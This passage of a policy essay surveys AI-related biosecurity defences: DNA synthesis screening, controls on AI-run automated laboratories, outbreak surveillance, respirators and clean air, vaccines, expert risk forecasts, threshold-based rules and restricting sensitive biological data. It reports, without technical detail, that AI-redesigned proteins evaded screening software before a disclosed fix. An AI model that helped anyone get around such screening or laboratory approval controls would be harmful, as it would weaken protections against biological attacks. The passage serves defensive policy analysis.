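In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in the journal *Science* that screening software could miss some dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. They had told governments and the software's makers well before publishing, and the makers improved their products. The improved software still missed about 3% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. IFP notes that a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way didn't reliably keep their function when researchers produced them. So a design that gets past the software isn't necessarily dangerous.

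Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, later tested four of the improved products on shorter pieces of DNA. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports that two could reliably recognise pieces of 50 nucleotides, the shortest that the new US policy covers. Upgraded versions of the other two did better than before. Horvitz still sees an urgent need for new screening methods.

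The episode is the closest thing in biology to a software patch. Researchers found a weakness, told the people who could fix it, and published after the repair. But better screening software makes no difference at suppliers that don't screen, so IFP argued in June 2026 that governments should first work on getting more suppliers to screen.

Five months later, Sentinel Bio sounded less comfortable with screening. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) wrote that progress in laboratory techniques and AI agents had weakened screening as a standalone safeguard, and that many current systems may need further repairs. They remain optimistic about fixing these systems, but say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped working well. Governments should take this warning seriously, because an organisation that has spent years promoting screening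 has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses.

### Laboratories that run themselves

Automated laboratories could make up for a user's lack of practical skill, which was one of the obstacles for the beginners in the Active Site trial. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into DNA experiments. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare its materials and fix some equipment failures. The demonstrations didn't involve cells or animals, and they don't show that a novice could do dangerous work there.

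AutoDNA simulates each experiment before running it, to catch mistakes such as measuring a sample that isn't in the machine yet. Turner points out that this doesn't show whether the experiment is a good idea. To prevent misuse, a laboratory would have to review experiments in advance, control who can request them and record who approved them. One of AutoDNA's creators agrees that it would need to require a person's permission at certain steps and have a way to pause work in progress.

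Few rules of this kind exist yet. Sentinel Bio began a programme in November 2026 that will cover automated laboratories and companies that do experiments for hire. Rules are probably easier to agree on while there are few such laboratories than after thousands of customers depend on them. There is the same opportunity to set rules early for benchtop synthesisers, but IFP could not find anyone working full-time on making the machines secure.

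### Finding an outbreak early

If prevention fails, the next task is to detect the outbreak early. When cases double every four days, a warning 12 days earlier comes when there are only an eighth as many cases. Health agencies can then trace contacts and isolate patients while there are few enough cases to manage, and scientists can start on a vaccine sooner.

Doctors find most outbreaks by noticing unusual illnesses, which works poorly if the early symptoms resemble flu. Several countries also test sewage for known viruses. Reading all the genetic material in a sample can reveal unfamiliar pathogens too. The technology exists, but a national system also needs many sampling sites, enough laboratories and officials who will act on an uncertain signal.

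Governments have begun to rebuild this capacity. The British government published a new approach to biosurveillance in July 2026, as part of the Cabinet Office's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* describes the US administration as reviving biosecurity work after earlier cuts to the departments responsible. Stopping and restarting such programmes is expensive because replacing experienced staff can take years.

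Surveillance may also discourage attacks by states if it helps investigators trace a pathogen to its source. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats attribution as a form of deterrence in its plan for US biosecurity. Attribution is less likely to deter a group that intends to claim responsibility.

### Masks and clean air

Masks and clean air work against almost any airborne disease, including new ones. That makes them especially useful against an engineered pathogen, because defenders don't have to guess what it will be.

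Reusable respirators are tight-fitting masks with replaceable filters, and governments can store them for years. At an assumed price of $30 each, respirators for 20 million essential workers would cost $600 million. Hospitals, power stations and food suppliers could then keep operating during a severe outbreak. A government could probably buy that many within one to three years. It would also have to distribute them and teach workers to wear them properly, which few governments have practised on that scale.

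Ventilation, filters and some kinds of ultraviolet light remove or disable germs in indoor air. If a room gets six changes of clean air an hour instead of two, the average amount of airborne virus falls by about two-thirds, assuming nothing else removes it. This helps people across the room much more than two people talking face to face. Clean air also reduces ordinary flu and colds, so the spending is useful even if no attack comes. But a country has to improve its buildings one at a time, and most owners aren't required to do it.

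### Vaccines and treatments

Regulators authorised the first widely tested COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020, about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was a record, but IFP notes that low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage.

AI can speed up vaccine design, but design wasn't the slow part of developing and delivering COVID-19 vaccines. Moderna settled on the sequence for its vaccine in about two days. Testing, manufacturing and distribution took nearly all the remaining time, and some people then refused the vaccine. Better AI will therefore shorten the wait for a vaccine only modestly unless governments also prepare factories, trial sites and faster approval procedures in advance.

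Vaccines or drugs that work against whole families of viruses could be ready before an attack, at least for the families that scientists know to worry about. Developing them takes years and steady funding. In August 2025, the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. mRNA vaccines had been the fastest type to develop in 2020. Gronvall told *Science* that vaccine development and hospital preparations deserve more money, whether the next pandemic is natural or deliberate.

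### What forecasters expect

How urgently governments should build all this depends on how likely an attack is. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical problem-solving, and fell back to 0.4% if AI models also had safeguards and DNA screening was mandatory.

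By these estimates, the two measures together would remove more than 90% of the risk that AI adds. But the forecast assumed safeguards that users can't easily remove, and many open-weight models don't have them. Most of the experts had also expected that AI wouldn't match the virologists until at least 2030, but the institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 already had.

In the institute's later survey, Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters who had predicted the Active Site trial's results how likely people were to cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was again 0.3%. After the forecasters learned that AI hadn't clearly helped beginners in the trial, 65 of them answered a second time. Of those, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The new median was 0.2%.

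The forecasters' median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and to 1.3% if half succeeded with AI. Even dramatic laboratory results would therefore raise the forecast risk much less than proportionately, presumably because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill.

These estimates are less precise than they look. In the first round of the second survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or lower and a quarter at 1% or higher, a 200-fold difference. Such epidemics are too rare for experience to show soon which estimates are right. The estimates grew closer together in the second round, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers by then, so the later estimates may not be more accurate.

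The virologists predicted the trial's result poorly, which shows that expertise in a subject does not guarantee good forecasts. The 15 people who predicted it best gave somewhat lower estimates of outbreak risk, 0.18% before the result and 0.10% after it. This is a reason to favour the lower estimates slightly, though predicting a trial is a different skill from predicting an attack.

The surveys are still useful for deciding how much to spend. If an epidemic that would kill 100,000 people has a 1.5% chance of happening each year, it causes 1,500 deaths a year on average, and reducing the risk to 0.4% would prevent 1,100 of them. If the experts overestimated the risk tenfold, the same proportional reduction would still prevent 110. Screening is cheap enough to be worthwhile in either case. A much more expensive or intrusive measure, such as a permanent ban on open-weight models, would need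 better evidence than these surveys.

Opinion polls are even less informative. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that 70% of more than 100 national security experts thought AI was meaningfully raising the risk of a biological weapon or would do so within two to three years. "Meaningfully" could mean anything from a small increase to a doubling.

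### Deciding in advance

Because forecasts are so uncertain, researchers at RAND propose that governments prepare responses and use them only if specific signs appear. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee, 2026) sets out an "if-then" framework for biological design tools. It identifies hazardous abilities a tool might acquire, the threshold at which each would become a serious risk, and the policy that should follow.

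For example, a government could announce that if a design tool passes a certain score on a harmless substitute task, its developer must limit the next version to vetted users. Below that score, researchers could publish freely. The government could also prepare earlier steps, such as stricter testing once a tool reaches half that score.

Unlike deciding case by case, this approach lets officials argue about the rules before an emergency and lets developers know what to expect, which OpenAI and Anthropic didn't know in June 2026. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* reports that participants in workshops RAND held with other specialists strongly supported the approach.

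Measuring the right thing in time is difficult. Academic groups publish many design tools openly, so a threshold has to trigger before release, and someone must test the tools while they are still private. Watching the training data is a partial solution, because a tool usually can't acquire a new ability until suitable data exist. Governments also have to keep to the threshold, which is of little use if officials raise it whenever a popular tool gets close.

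### Accidents

AI could also cause biological harm without any attacker. Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman argue in GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* that policymakers have concentrated on deliberate misuse and neglected accidents. Laboratory accidents have long happened in both ordinary research and secret weapons programmes, such as the one that leaked anthrax at Sverdlovsk. AI will probably lead more people to attempt more ambitious experiments, so accidents could become more common even if each experiment is as safe as before.

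Sudarshan and Hersman worry particularly about what they call gray zone actors, such as hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories that handle dangerous material without proper precautions. These people usually mean no harm. They propose four steps:

- AI companies would require evidence of good safety practice before giving anyone access to their most capable biology models.
- A central registry would collect accidents and near misses that involve AI.
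- Insurers, investors and funders would consider a laboratory's safety standards.
- Automated laboratories would have containment standards and rules for when to stop an experiment.

This approach has the practical advantage of not requiring anyone to judge intent. An inspector can check whether a laboratory stores its samples safely without knowing what the research is for. Training and record-keeping also make unauthorised work easier to notice. The approach does much less against a state programme with excellent safety practices, and GovAI presents it as a foundation for other security measures, not a replacement.

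### Restricting the most dangerous data

Many people who favour guided diffusion accept one narrow form of blocking, which is to restrict the biological data most useful for making a pathogen more dangerous. Most biological data would stay public. Bettelheim and Owens report that researchers are most concerned about data that link a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. A design tool trained on a lot of such data might make it easier to create dangerous pathogens.

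*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes a RAND report that sets out nine measures against AI-enabled attacks, including limits on access to sensitive datasets. The report's lead author, Steph Guerra, proposes tiers of access that would still let legitimate scientists use the most sensitive data. Some developers have already restricted their own training data. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data for Evo 2, its model of DNA.

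The proposal avoids several problems that make AI models hard to block. New data of this kind has to come from slow, expensive laboratory work, so there are relatively few sources to control. The restriction also affects a small number of researchers instead of everyone who uses a chatbot. It could last longer than a restriction on a model, because cheaper computing doesn't replace missing measurements.

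A slow or unfair process for granting access to these data would weaken another defence, because the same data can help scientists predict how a virus will evolve and design vaccines in advance. Scientists in poorer countries might find it hardest to get approval. Data that are already public will remain public, and better AI may eventually need less data to reach the same result. These are good reasons to limit the rules to a short list of datasets, mostly new ones, and to set a deadline for answering applications.

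Governments can also decide not to produce some data. In July 2026, the White House issued a policy on high-risk life sciences research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, as saying that some categories of research, including dangerous gain-of-function work, are "too risky to pursue".

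### Does biology favour the attacker?

Amodei is pessimistic about biology because a pathogen spreads by itself. Others reply that an attacker first has to complete a series of physical steps, during which defenders can intervene. A toolkit from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes policies that could interrupt this process at different points, whether or not the attacker uses AI.

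Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different periods. Before a pathogen is released, the attacker has to complete every step, so defenders need to stop only one. If an attack involves five steps and defenders have an independent 20% chance of stopping it at each, they will stop about 67% of attempts. After a release, the attacker has most of the advantage.

The number of steps in an attack matters less than how good the chance is of stopping it at each one. IFP found more than 200 possible places to intervene but considered only a few strong, mainly synthetic DNA, supplies of live pathogens, and contract laboratories. Automation could mean the attacker no longer has to do some steps at all, but it would also involve a company that can refuse the work.

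Defenders can also contain some outbreaks after a release. Suppose each infected person infects three others. If masks and clean air cut transmission by half, that number falls to 1.5. If early detection lets health workers isolate enough people to cut it by another 40%, it falls to 0.9, and the outbreak shrinks even without a vaccine. Stopping a disease as contagious as measles, with about 15 infections per case, would require cutting transmission by more than 93%, which these measures probably couldn't achieve for long.

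Guerra told Owens that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". If so, there is still time for defences that can be built quickly, such as DNA screening, rules for automated laboratories and stockpiles of masks. Open-weight models trail the frontier by a few months, and vaccines for unknown diseases and clean air in most buildings will almost certainly take longer than that.
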